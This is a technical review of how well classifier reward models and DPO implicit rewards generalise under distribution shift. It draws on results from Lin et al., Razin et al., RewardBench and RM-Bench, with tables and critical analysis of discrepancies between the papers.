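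Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each reward. They tried several learning rates and one to three epochs (passes through the training data), plus several values of β for DPO, and kept the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. These were one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the classifier and two epochs at 10⁻⁶ for DPO.

### The nine settings

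The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the seeds, and those in the out-of-distribution columns are also averaged over the five test sets. A positive gap means the classifier was more accurate.

| Base model | Trained on | Classifier, in distribution | Implicit, in distribution | Gap | Classifier, out of distribution | Implicit, out of distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
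| Gemma-2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 0.7 | 62.2 | 59.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 59.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 2.7 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | −3.6 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 2.6 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 1.3 |
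| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | −2.3 | 64.6 | 62.6 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 1.6 | 68.1 | 63.2 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | −0.1 | 69.2 | 66.4 | 2.8 |
| **Mean** | | 76.6 | 76.7 | −0.1 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 2.8 |

In distribution, the classifier and the implicit DPO reward each led in four of the nine settings and tied in the other. Out of distribution, the classifier led in all nine, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Its mean lead was 2.8 points, which is the "3%" in the paper's abstract. If the two rewards were equally good, the chance of the same one leading in all nine settings would be about 1 in 256. The settings share base models and test sets, so the actual chance is somewhat higher, but luck is still a poor explanation.

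Switching from the implicit reward to a classifier recovers only a small part of the accuracy lost to the distribution shift. On unfamiliar data, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by about 13. The classifier kept roughly three fifths of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing, and the implicit reward kept about half.

When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the classifier on held-out HH-RLHF pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate out of distribution (66.3% against 68.3%). A weaker fit to the training source can't explain why its accuracy fell by 9.0 points while the classifier's fell by 3.4. Choosing a reward model by held-out accuracy is therefore risky, because it would have selected the model that did worse out of distribution here and, by smaller margins, in three other settings.

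Not every gap in the table is clearly larger than the variation across seeds. For Gemma-7B trained on Chatbot Arena, the out-of-distribution gap is 1.0 point, while the standard deviation across seeds is 1.4 points for the implicit reward and 3.1 for the classifier, so this setting alone is not good evidence of a difference. The gap for Mistral-7B trained on HH-RLHF is much stronger evidence, at 4.9 points with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.1.

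The average gap doesn't clearly depend on model size. It falls from 3.7 points for Gemma 2B to 1.4 for Gemma 7B, but it is 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which is as large as the bigger Gemma. The training set also seems to matter, with average gaps of 3.8 points after HH-RLHF, 2.6 after UltraFeedback and 2.0 after Chatbot Arena, but three datasets that differ in size, style and annotator are too few to explain why.

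### Two headline figures that need care

Lin and colleagues also report, in the published version, that the classifier was more accurate than the implicit DPO reward in 52.4% of in-distribution comparisons and 95.2% of out-of-distribution ones. The second figure is almost certainly based on accuracy averaged over the five test sets. The classifier wins less consistently on individual test sets, as the Gemma-2B results below show. The percentages correspond to 11 and 20 wins out of 21, but nine settings with three seeds each should give 27 comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

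The abstract gives a mean drop of 3 points and a maximum of 7, but the largest gap in the main experiment's accuracy tables is 5.0 points, for Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar. The 7 may come from a single test set for one of the larger models, for which the paper reports only averages, or from its separate test on RewardBench, where one average differs by 6.9 points. The range of 1 to 5 points is better documented.

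### Where the implicit reward did better

Lin and colleagues report the Gemma-2B results by test set. Each entry below is the classifier's accuracy minus the implicit reward's, in percentage points, and brackets mark the in-distribution test sets.

| Trained on | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Nectar | WebGPT | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | (3.5) | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
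| Chatbot Arena | −0.8 | (1.3) | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.8 | 4.7 | (−0.3) | 5.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the classifier in 4 of the 15 out-of-distribution tests, each time by a small margin. After training on Chatbot Arena, it led on UltraFeedback (67.0% against 66.2%) and on Nectar (68.8% against 67.8%). After training on HH-RLHF, it led on summaries by 1.3 points and on WebGPT by less than a tenth of a point. The classifier led in the other eleven tests, by more than 3 points in seven of them.

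Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward suffers most under heavy shifts, and they point out that Chatbot Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets. The rest of the table fits this poorly. UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena also resemble each other, yet the implicit reward was ahead in one direction and 3.2 points behind in the other. The move from Claude's conversations to summaries of Reddit posts is surely a heavy one, and there the implicit reward had its largest lead. (Both rewards were close to guessing on that test, at 56.5% and 55.2%, so the lead may mean little.)

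Nectar takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so for models trained on either of those, it partly tests new answers to familiar kinds of question. Their gaps on Nectar are 5.0 and 4.3 points, among the largest in the table. Unfamiliar answers may therefore matter more to the implicit reward than unfamiliar prompts, although results from one small base model are weak evidence.

The breakdown also disagrees with the main results. Its five out-of-distribution entries for Chatbot Arena average to a gap of 0.8 points, whereas the gap in the summary is 3.0 for the same model and training set. The figures are 2.4 and 4.4 for HH-RLHF, and 3.1 and 3.6 for UltraFeedback. The Chatbot Arena discrepancy is several times larger than the variation between seeds, so the two sets of numbers evidently come from different runs. The classifier is ahead on average in both, but the size of its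 lead for Gemma-2B is uncertain by a point or two.

### Changing one thing at a time

The six datasets differ in many ways, so Lin and colleagues ran two more tests with Gemma-2B to isolate prompt shift and response shift. They used the same training settings as before.

The prompt-shift test moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles but kept the same annotators, which removes the change of judge that makes the main experiment harder to interpret. The text to be summarised still changes a great deal, for example from someone's account of a quarrel with a flatmate to a news report.

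The response-shift test used two sets of new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the other from a Llama-3-8B model after iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled both sets by the same procedure as the original UltraFeedback data. The second set matters more in practice because it resembles what a reward model has to score in later rounds of iterative DPO.

The implicit reward was less accurate than the classifier under both shifts, so the gap in the main result cannot come only from changes of annotator between datasets, and neither kind of shift is solely responsible for it. The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because the paper shows these accuracies only in a bar chart, and each test used one base model and one training set. Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback already had an in-distribution gap of 2.7 points in the main experiment, so part of the gap under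 response shift is probably not due to the change in answers.

### Was the comparison fair?

The most obvious worry is that DPO trained for two epochs and the classifier for one. A second epoch could tie the implicit reward more closely to the wording of its training answers. The hyperparameter search provides a partial check. With Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, two epochs at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶ produced 81.2% for the classifier and 80.5% for the implicit reward. The classifier's chosen setting reached 81.4%, so a second epoch barely affected it. DPO with one epoch reached at most 80.0%. But these are all in-distribution accuracies, so they don't show how a one-epoch implicit reward would have ranked out-of-distribution pairs.

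A second worry is that Lin and colleagues tuned only the Gemma models on UltraFeedback, then reused those settings everywhere. This could handicap whichever method is more sensitive to the settings. In the search, accuracy varied by 2.4 points for DPO and 1.4 for the classifier, so reusing settings could probably hurt DPO slightly more. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the Gemma models trained on UltraFeedback also have out-of-distribution gaps of 3.6 and 1.3 points.

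The experiment's scope is a more serious limit than its fairness. The base models have 2 to 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and early 2024. Lin and colleagues note that the data is in English and covers chat, instruction following and summaries, and that none of the training sets is about code or reasoning. They add that nobody outside the developers knows what data the base models were pretrained on. This should affect both rewards alike, since they start from the same model, but it leaves some doubt about how unfamiliar the test sets were.

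### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full design, training on each of several datasets and testing on all the others, with models released in 2025 or 2026. Several papers contain narrower comparisons that are relevant to parts of it.

The closest check is by Razin and colleagues, who used six models released in 2024, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Yong Lin co-wrote both papers, so the check is not fully independent. It does remove the difference in epochs, because both rewards were trained for five epochs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. After training, both ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. The team also tried higher and lower learning rates and values of β on one of the six models, Llama-3.1-8B, and the pattern stayed the same.

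On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the classifier's average accuracy was 75.2% and the implicit reward's 64.6%. The classifier was ahead for all six models with all three seeds. A gap of more than 10 points in distribution is a very different result from Lin and colleagues' average of zero, and different from the 1.7 points that their three UltraFeedback settings average. (Out of distribution, the direction of the gap in this experiment depended on the kind of shift.)

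The amount of training data may account for much of the difference. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and Lin and colleagues on roughly 100,000. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that varied this amount. The team trained both rewards with the same settings, using GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. The training data was between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. For both kinds of label, the classifier pulled ahead as the number of comparisons fell.

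That fits the idea that the implicit reward needs more data to reach the same accuracy, and with 100,000 pairs it may have had enough to catch up in distribution. But one result in Lin and colleagues' table counts against this idea: the implicit reward was ahead with two of the three base models on held-out pairs from Chatbot Arena, by far the smallest of their training sets. The GPT-2 experiment had no out-of-distribution test, so it can't show whether more data would close the gap on unfamiliar pairs.

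*D2PO* (2024), which predates Lin and colleagues' paper, proposes a way of updating a reward model during policy training. It includes a small comparison of a classifier and a DPO reward that had learned from the same data and were equally accurate on held-out pairs. The comparison used three artificial tasks, one of which rewards an answer for the number of different nouns in it. On answers from slightly later in the policy's training, the classifier's accuracy was 57%, 53% and 48%, and the DPO reward's was 56%, 44% and 41%. After both were trained on 50 new pairs, the classifier's accuracy rose to 60%, 55% and 56%, while the DPO reward's did not change. With only 250 test pairs per task, differences of a few points could be noise, and *D2PO* calls the results "not conclusive", but their direction agrees with Lin and colleagues' results.

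Benchmarks include newer models, but without the matched training data of Lin and colleagues' experiment. In *RMGAP*, the implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B, a DPO model built on Llama 3.1, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model built on the same Llama model. The two were trained on different preference data, so it is unclear how much of the 12.6-point difference comes from how each computes its score.

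## Which kinds of shift hurt the implicit reward, and which do not?

In Lin and colleagues' main experiment, the classifier had higher average accuracy than the implicit reward in all nine out-of-distribution settings. Razin and colleagues tested different kinds of shift separately and found more mixed results. After training on chat, the implicit reward was less accurate than the classifier on reworded and translated answers, but more accurate on mathematics and code.

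### The experiment

Razin and colleagues started from six instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 3B) and three Llama 3 models (1B, 3B and 8B). They trained both rewards on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback and, in separate runs, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems with correct and incorrect solutions. Razin and colleagues used three random seeds per model, so each reward had 18 runs on each training set. They set β to 0.01 throughout.

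The team tested every run on the same seven sets of 200 pairs. Four are versions of the UltraFeedback test pairs: the originals, a paraphrase, a French translation and a Spanish translation. To make the paraphrases, the team told GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning and reuse as few of the original words as possible. They checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found 39 valid, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the full 400. They translated the answers but not the prompts, so an English question has a French or Spanish answer. The other three sets are RewardMATH, the RewardBench mathematics pairs and the RewardBench code pairs.

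These are the average accuracies in percent. A positive gap means the classifier was more accurate.

| Trained on | Test pairs | Classifier | Implicit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | In distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 | 10.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 | 6.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 | −9.9 |
| RewardMATH | In distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 | −0.1 |
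| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 | −1.2 |

The implicit reward is therefore not always worse out of distribution. But these averages combine test sets with very different results, as the breakdown shows. The "runs" columns separately count the runs where the classifier was ahead, where the two were within one point of each other, and where the implicit reward was ahead.

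| Test set | Classifier, after chat | Implicit, after chat | Runs | Classifier, after maths | Implicit, after maths | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 7 / 2 / 9 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 10 / 3 / 5 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 13 / 3 / 2 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 16 / 2 / 0 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 10 / 4 / 4 |
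| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 4 / 0 / 14 | 98.8 | 51.5 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 7 / 4 / 7 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 3 / 12 / 3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0 / 5 / 13 | 60.4 | 74.0 | 2 / 0 / 16 |

### Paraphrase and translation after chat training

The classifier was more accurate than the implicit reward on paraphrases in all 18 runs and on translations in most runs, but it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original test pairs. Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, so the gap barely changed. Translation hurt the classifier more, lowering its accuracy by 10.7 points in French and 9.0 in Spanish, compared with 3.0 and 3.4 for the implicit reward.

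Relative to guessing, paraphrasing hurt the implicit reward more than the classifier. It removed nearly half of the implicit reward's advantage over 50% and about a quarter of the classifier's. Translation into French hurt the classifier more, removing about two fifths of its advantage and a fifth of the implicit reward's.

Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary held-out pairs are a mild token-level shift, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. On this view, the implicit reward had already lost much of its accuracy before any paraphrasing. This is plausible, since both rewards fitted the training pairs almost perfectly and the implicit reward's accuracy then fell much further on new pairs. But the held-out pairs also have new prompts, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone.

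The translation results are also hard to explain by shared words alone. A French answer shares fewer tokens with the English training data than an English paraphrase does, yet the implicit reward was more accurate in French (61.6%) than on paraphrases (57.9%). Perhaps translation preserves more of an answer's structure, while the instruction to avoid the original words made the paraphrases read oddly. The difference may also be partly noise, because all four chat test sets come from the same 200 pairs and the reported variation between seeds doesn't reflect how results would change with a different 200.

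Evidence from other reward models fits the translation result. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 24 reward models. Classifiers and implicit rewards both lost more than 8% on average, and the worst of each lost more than 13%. The models differed in training data and base model, so this can't rule out a modest difference between the two types, but translation clearly harms classifiers too. Rewording in general can also seriously hurt strong reward models. In *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta that alters inputs without changing which answer is better, leading models sometimes fell well below 50% accuracy.

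### Mathematics and code after chat training

About three quarters of the implicit reward's average lead of 9.9 points under domain shift comes from one test set, RewardBench mathematics, where it led by 22.4 points. On RewardMATH the two rewards were level. The difference is surprising because both test sets take their problems from MATH500, a collection of 500 competition problems.

RewardBench and RewardMATH differ in who wrote their mathematics solutions. According to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from GPT-4. RewardMATH uses a GPT-4 rewrite as the correct solution and nine incorrect solutions from language models. The human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones. A reward model can therefore do well on RewardBench mathematics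 by recognising which solution a person wrote, without checking the mathematics.

The implicit reward may have favoured short answers. It adds up one term per token, so if DPO has made typical tokens slightly less probable, every extra token lowers the score. The classifier may have had the opposite bias, because a reward model trained on GPT-4's chat preferences could easily learn to score detailed answers higher. Both explanations are inferences, but they would account for a large gap on RewardBench that disappears on RewardMATH.

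If the reward will be used to train a policy to solve problems, the tie on RewardMATH is better evidence than the 22-point lead on RewardBench mathematics. Kim and colleagues found that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with how well a policy performs after optimisation against the reward model, while RewardBench mathematics scores show almost no correlation. But the tie isn't consistent across runs. The classifier and the implicit reward each scored higher in seven of the 18, so the base model or the seed can determine which is ahead.

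The implicit reward did better on code, and this result is harder to dismiss. After chat training, it scored 83.0% and the classifier 75.4%, and the classifier didn't lead by more than a point in any run. After mathematics training, the implicit reward led by 13.6 points and scored higher in 16 of 18 runs. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

One possible reason is that RewardBench's code pairs set a working program against a version with a bug in it, so the two answers may be identical apart from a few tokens. Both answers contribute the same terms to the implicit reward up to the first difference. These terms cancel in the comparison, leaving only those from the altered token and the text after it. The classifier has to detect the same small change from a single vector that summarises the whole program. The implicit reward's sensitivity to individual tokens, which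 is a weakness on paraphrases, would then help it find bugs. Nobody has tested this explanation in the matched experiments, and it wouldn't necessarily apply to two correct-looking programs written in different ways.

### After training on mathematics

Training on RewardMATH produced the largest gap in the experiment. The classifier ranked 98.8% of the RewardBench mathematics pairs correctly, while the implicit reward ranked 51.5% correctly, little better than guessing. The classifier scored higher in all 18 runs. Both scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, so the gap can't come from a difference in how well they learned the original task.

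Both rewards could have reached 97% largely by giving high scores to correct solutions they had seen in training, though. Razin and colleagues drew 1,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs at random from a dataset based on about 500 problems, each with only one correct solution, so most of the test pairs almost certainly contain a correct solution that also appeared in training.

If so, the RewardBench result suggests that only the classifier identified a familiar solution when it was reworded. RewardBench's correct solutions are human-written answers to the same problems, and RewardMATH's are probably rewrites of them. This overlap is inferred from how the datasets were built. It would make the test an unusually direct measure of sensitivity to wording, but poor evidence of how either reward scores unseen mathematics.

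Under domain shift, the classifier averaged 50.5% and the implicit reward 51.7%. Both scored below 50% on the four chat test sets, so neither is usable for chat after training only on mathematics. The implicit reward's slightly higher average comes entirely from code. Without the code pairs, the classifier averages 48.1% and the implicit reward 46.1%.

Razin and colleagues also trained a generative reward model, which scores an answer by the probability that the language model outputs "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct. After chat training, it scored similarly to the classifier, with 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. After mathematics training, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics and between 53.0% and 55.2% on the four chat sets, ahead of the implicit reward on each. The poor result on reworded mathematics therefore appears when the score comes from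 the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, not in every reward that uses a language model's output layer.

### A conflict over reasoning

Lin and colleagues' results on RewardBench appear to contradict the domain-shift result. They tested the Gemma-2B reward models on its reasoning category, which combines mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the classifier scored 82.95% and the implicit reward 71.74%. Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but found that the implicit reward did better than the classifier in both subjects.

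The two papers conflict, and Lin and colleagues' own results are also mixed. The implicit reward was behind after training on UltraFeedback but ahead by a slightly larger margin after training on Chatbot Arena. In the table, the figures for Razin and colleagues are the means of their mathematics and code accuracies.

| Experiment | Training data | Approximate number of pairs | Classifier | Implicit | Gap |
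|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70.34 | 64.95 | 5.39 |
| Lin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 82.95 | 71.74 | 11.21 |
| Lin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | 62.02 | 73.64 | −11.62 |
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 | −15.0 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the classifier. Its accuracy ranges from 62% to 83%, while the implicit reward's ranges from 65% to 78%. Between the two experiments on UltraFeedback, the classifier's accuracy differs by about 20 points and the implicit reward's by about 7. The main question is therefore why Lin and colleagues' UltraFeedback classifier did so well.

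The difference in base model is one possible explanation. Lin and colleagues used Gemma-2B, from the first generation of Gemma, while Razin and colleagues used a second-generation Gemma model and five others. But the classifier had no clear lead on code in any of the 18 chat-trained runs, so Gemma-2B would have to behave differently from all six newer models. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the classifier also beat the implicit reward in some cases and lost to it in others, which the base model alone can't explain because it was Gemma-2B throughout.

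Lin and colleagues also used different training settings, with a higher β (0.03 against 0.01), a higher learning rate for the classifier and fewer epochs. These differences are unlikely to be the main cause, because the implicit reward still did at least as well as the classifier under domain shift when Razin and colleagues varied β and the learning rate on Llama-3.1-8B.

The amount and variety of training data are a more likely explanation, though this is still an inference. The implicit reward leads in the two experiments with the fewest training pairs, and the classifier leads in the two with the most. UltraFeedback draws on several broad instruction collections, so 100,000 pairs probably include many mathematics and code prompts, while a random 2,000 include few. RewardBench reasoning may therefore not have been much of a domain shift for the larger run.

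This explanation may be wrong, because the datasets differ in content as well as size, and four data points can't separate the two effects. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, scarce data hurt the implicit reward more than the classifier, though only on familiar kinds of pairs. For the explanation to hold, scarce data would have to hurt the implicit reward more in distribution but the classifier more on reasoning. Training both from the same base model on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs would show whether size is the cause.

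The test sets also differed. Razin and colleagues sampled 200 pairs from each subject and excluded texts longer than 512 tokens. In Lin and colleagues' table, all three reasoning scores for the implicit reward match whole numbers of correct answers out of 368, and none of the classifier's do. The full category has about 1,430 pairs, so the team apparently scored the implicit reward on only about a quarter of them. If that quarter had a different mix of mathematics and code from the full category, the sizes of the gaps could be misleading. But a different mix can't easily explain the change of sign, because the team would have used the same 368 pairs after every training set.

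Lin and colleagues call the Chatbot Arena result surprising and suggest it may be due to the chat datasets in RewardBench. Those datasets could help explain the implicit reward's lead on easy chat pairs (95.8% versus 89.6%), but not its larger lead on reasoning. They say reasoning needs further study because none of their training sets was designed to teach it.

### Can token-level and domain shift be separated?

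RewardBench mathematics falls into different categories of shift depending on the training set. This is not a contradiction, but changing the dataset often changes the subject, wording and writer together, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Even the move from RewardMATH to RewardBench mathematics changes more than the wording. The correct solutions may be paraphrases of each other, but the incorrect ones come from different sources and may contain different mistakes. The UltraFeedback paraphrases are a cleaner test because the prompts and the meaning of both answers stay the same. However, they keep GPT-4's original labels. If GPT-4 preferred an answer partly for its phrasing, the label may be wrong after rewriting, which would lower the measured accuracy of both rewards.

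Surface form also seems to affect results within a domain shift. After chat training, the implicit reward led on RewardBench mathematics but not on RewardMATH, which uses the same pool of problems, so the unfamiliar subject alone can't explain the lead.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the token-level half of Razin and colleagues' distinction than for the domain half. When the wording changed, the implicit reward was less accurate than the classifier in both training settings, and one of the gaps was very large. Under domain shift, the results were mixed. The implicit reward led on code and on RewardBench mathematics, though its mathematics lead may depend on style. It tied with the classifier on other mathematics, and the chat results were near chance. Razin and colleagues also expect factors other than wording to matter. A direct way to test the effect of style would be to rewrite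 both solutions in each RewardBench mathematics pair in the same style and at a similar length, then measure how much of the implicit reward's 22-point lead remains.

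## What do benchmarks of reward models show?

Public benchmarks test dozens of finished reward models on the same items, and in most of them classifiers rank above implicit DPO rewards. The main exception is a comparison on RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, between classifiers and DPO models trained on the same preference data. The DPO model scored higher on all four datasets, whereas classifiers had done better in Lin and colleagues' controlled experiment.

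### How a benchmark scores a DPO model

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which measures how accurately reward models rank answers in each of four categories, namely chat, hard chat questions, safety and reasoning. To score a DPO model, the benchmark's software computes the implicit reward, which requires each answer's log-probability under both the trained policy and the reference model.

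An evaluator can only compute a DPO model's implicit reward if they know which reference model the developers used, and developers don't always disclose it. Lambert and colleagues give Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models as examples, since their documentation contains little more than "trained with DPO". In such cases, the evaluator can guess the reference model or rank answers by the policy's probability alone, which is equivalent to assuming that the reference model gives every answer a probability of 1.

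Removing the reference model can reverse a ranking. In the earlier two-answer example, the implicit reward ranked blotting first because its probability had risen. Without the reference model, scrubbing ranks first because the policy gives it a probability of 0.57, against 0.43 for blotting. Long answers are also penalised, because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability.

### What a missing or wrong reference model costs

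Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models with and without a reference model. All 14 were less accurate without it, by 4.5 to 18.0 percentage points. The table shows six of the models and the mean of all 14. The last four columns give the change in each category, in percentage points.

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
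| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 72.2 | 64.1 | +25.1 | −30.7 | −26.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| **Mean of all 14** | 74.5 | 62.9 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

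The whole drop in accuracy comes from safety and hard chat. Reasoning accuracy rose slightly on average, probably because many of those items pair a working program with a buggy copy that differs by one or two tokens. A language model already assigns low probability to bugs, so raw probability is often enough to pick the right program. A high reasoning score on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that DPO taught a model anything about good answers.

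The three Qwen models in the test gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat when the reference model was removed, possibly because the evaluators had used the wrong one. Qwen's documentation doesn't make clear which reference model is correct. If they did use the wrong one, the models' small overall losses understate how much the right reference model helps.

Using the wrong reference model can be worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to roughly chance. The likely reason is that two separately trained models can assign a long answer log-probabilities that differ by far more than the change DPO made. Subtracting one log-probability from the other then mostly measures the models' general differences in style and vocabulary.

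### RewardBench's ranking

Classifiers took the first seven places among the open models in the 2024 paper, with scores from 78.7 to 89.0. The best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, came eighth with 77.4. The difference was largest on "Prior Sets", a group of older preference datasets that includes Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and the Reddit summaries. Within the top twenty, DPO models scored 48% to 56% on these sets, compared with 71% to 75% for classifiers.

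Some classifiers elsewhere in the ranking had trained on the training portions of those datasets. Lambert and colleagues point out that the Starling classifiers had not, yet one of them scored 71.4%. (Starling's developers made Nectar, which borrows some of its prompts from HH-RLHF, so the test was perhaps not wholly unfamiliar.)

These results are consistent with the gap found in controlled comparisons, but the benchmarked models differ in more than their training method. Several of the leading classifiers were built on Llama 3, while many of the DPO models started from older Llama 2 or Mistral models. Small differences in data also affect scores. Zephyr 7B alpha and beta are both DPO models and differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, yet alpha scored 74.3% on safety and beta 61.0%.

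### RM-Bench: one writer, a small error and three styles

Many benchmark items pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tried to close off this shortcut by having GPT-4o write both answers to almost every prompt. (The exception is requests that a model should refuse, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer.)

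For each chat pair, GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. In one pair, the short versions are identical except that the correct one says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the pair consists of one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

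They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that simply gives higher scores to long, formatted answers does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the paper, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones.

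### The result in favour of DPO

To compare the two kinds of reward, Liu and colleagues used the Tulu 2.5 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had trained these from one starting model, Tulu 2 13B, which also serves as the DPO models' reference. For each dataset, they trained a classifier and a DPO model on the same examples. They used about 61,000 from each of HH-RLHF, StackExchange (answers from question-and-answer websites) and Nectar, and 20,000 from Chatbot Arena. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench, in percent:

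| Trained on | Classifier | Implicit, with reference | Implicit, without reference | Lead of implicit over classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 2.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 | 3.0 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 5.3 |
| **Mean** | 55.8 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 3.8 |

The mean lead of 3.8 points is slightly larger than the classifier's mean lead of 2.8 points in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Without the reference model, the DPO models fell behind the classifiers on every dataset and averaged no better than guessing.

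The formula for DPO's implicit reward includes the reference model, so removing that model leaves the wrong formula. The resulting drop in scores shows that DPO models need the reference model, but it doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the reference model is why DPO models beat classifiers.

The detailed results show where the advantage comes from. Each entry below is the implicit reward's accuracy minus the classifier's, in percentage points.

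| Trained on | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.5 | −3.2 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −15.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| StackExchange | 7.6 | −1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | −7.2 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 10.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 25.2 | 8.8 | −20.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 13.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 5.8 | −4.2 | 6.0 | 14.0 |

Chat accounts for about 70% of the overall lead. On mathematics and code, all eight models scored between 47% and 55%, so neither kind of reward reliably distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones.

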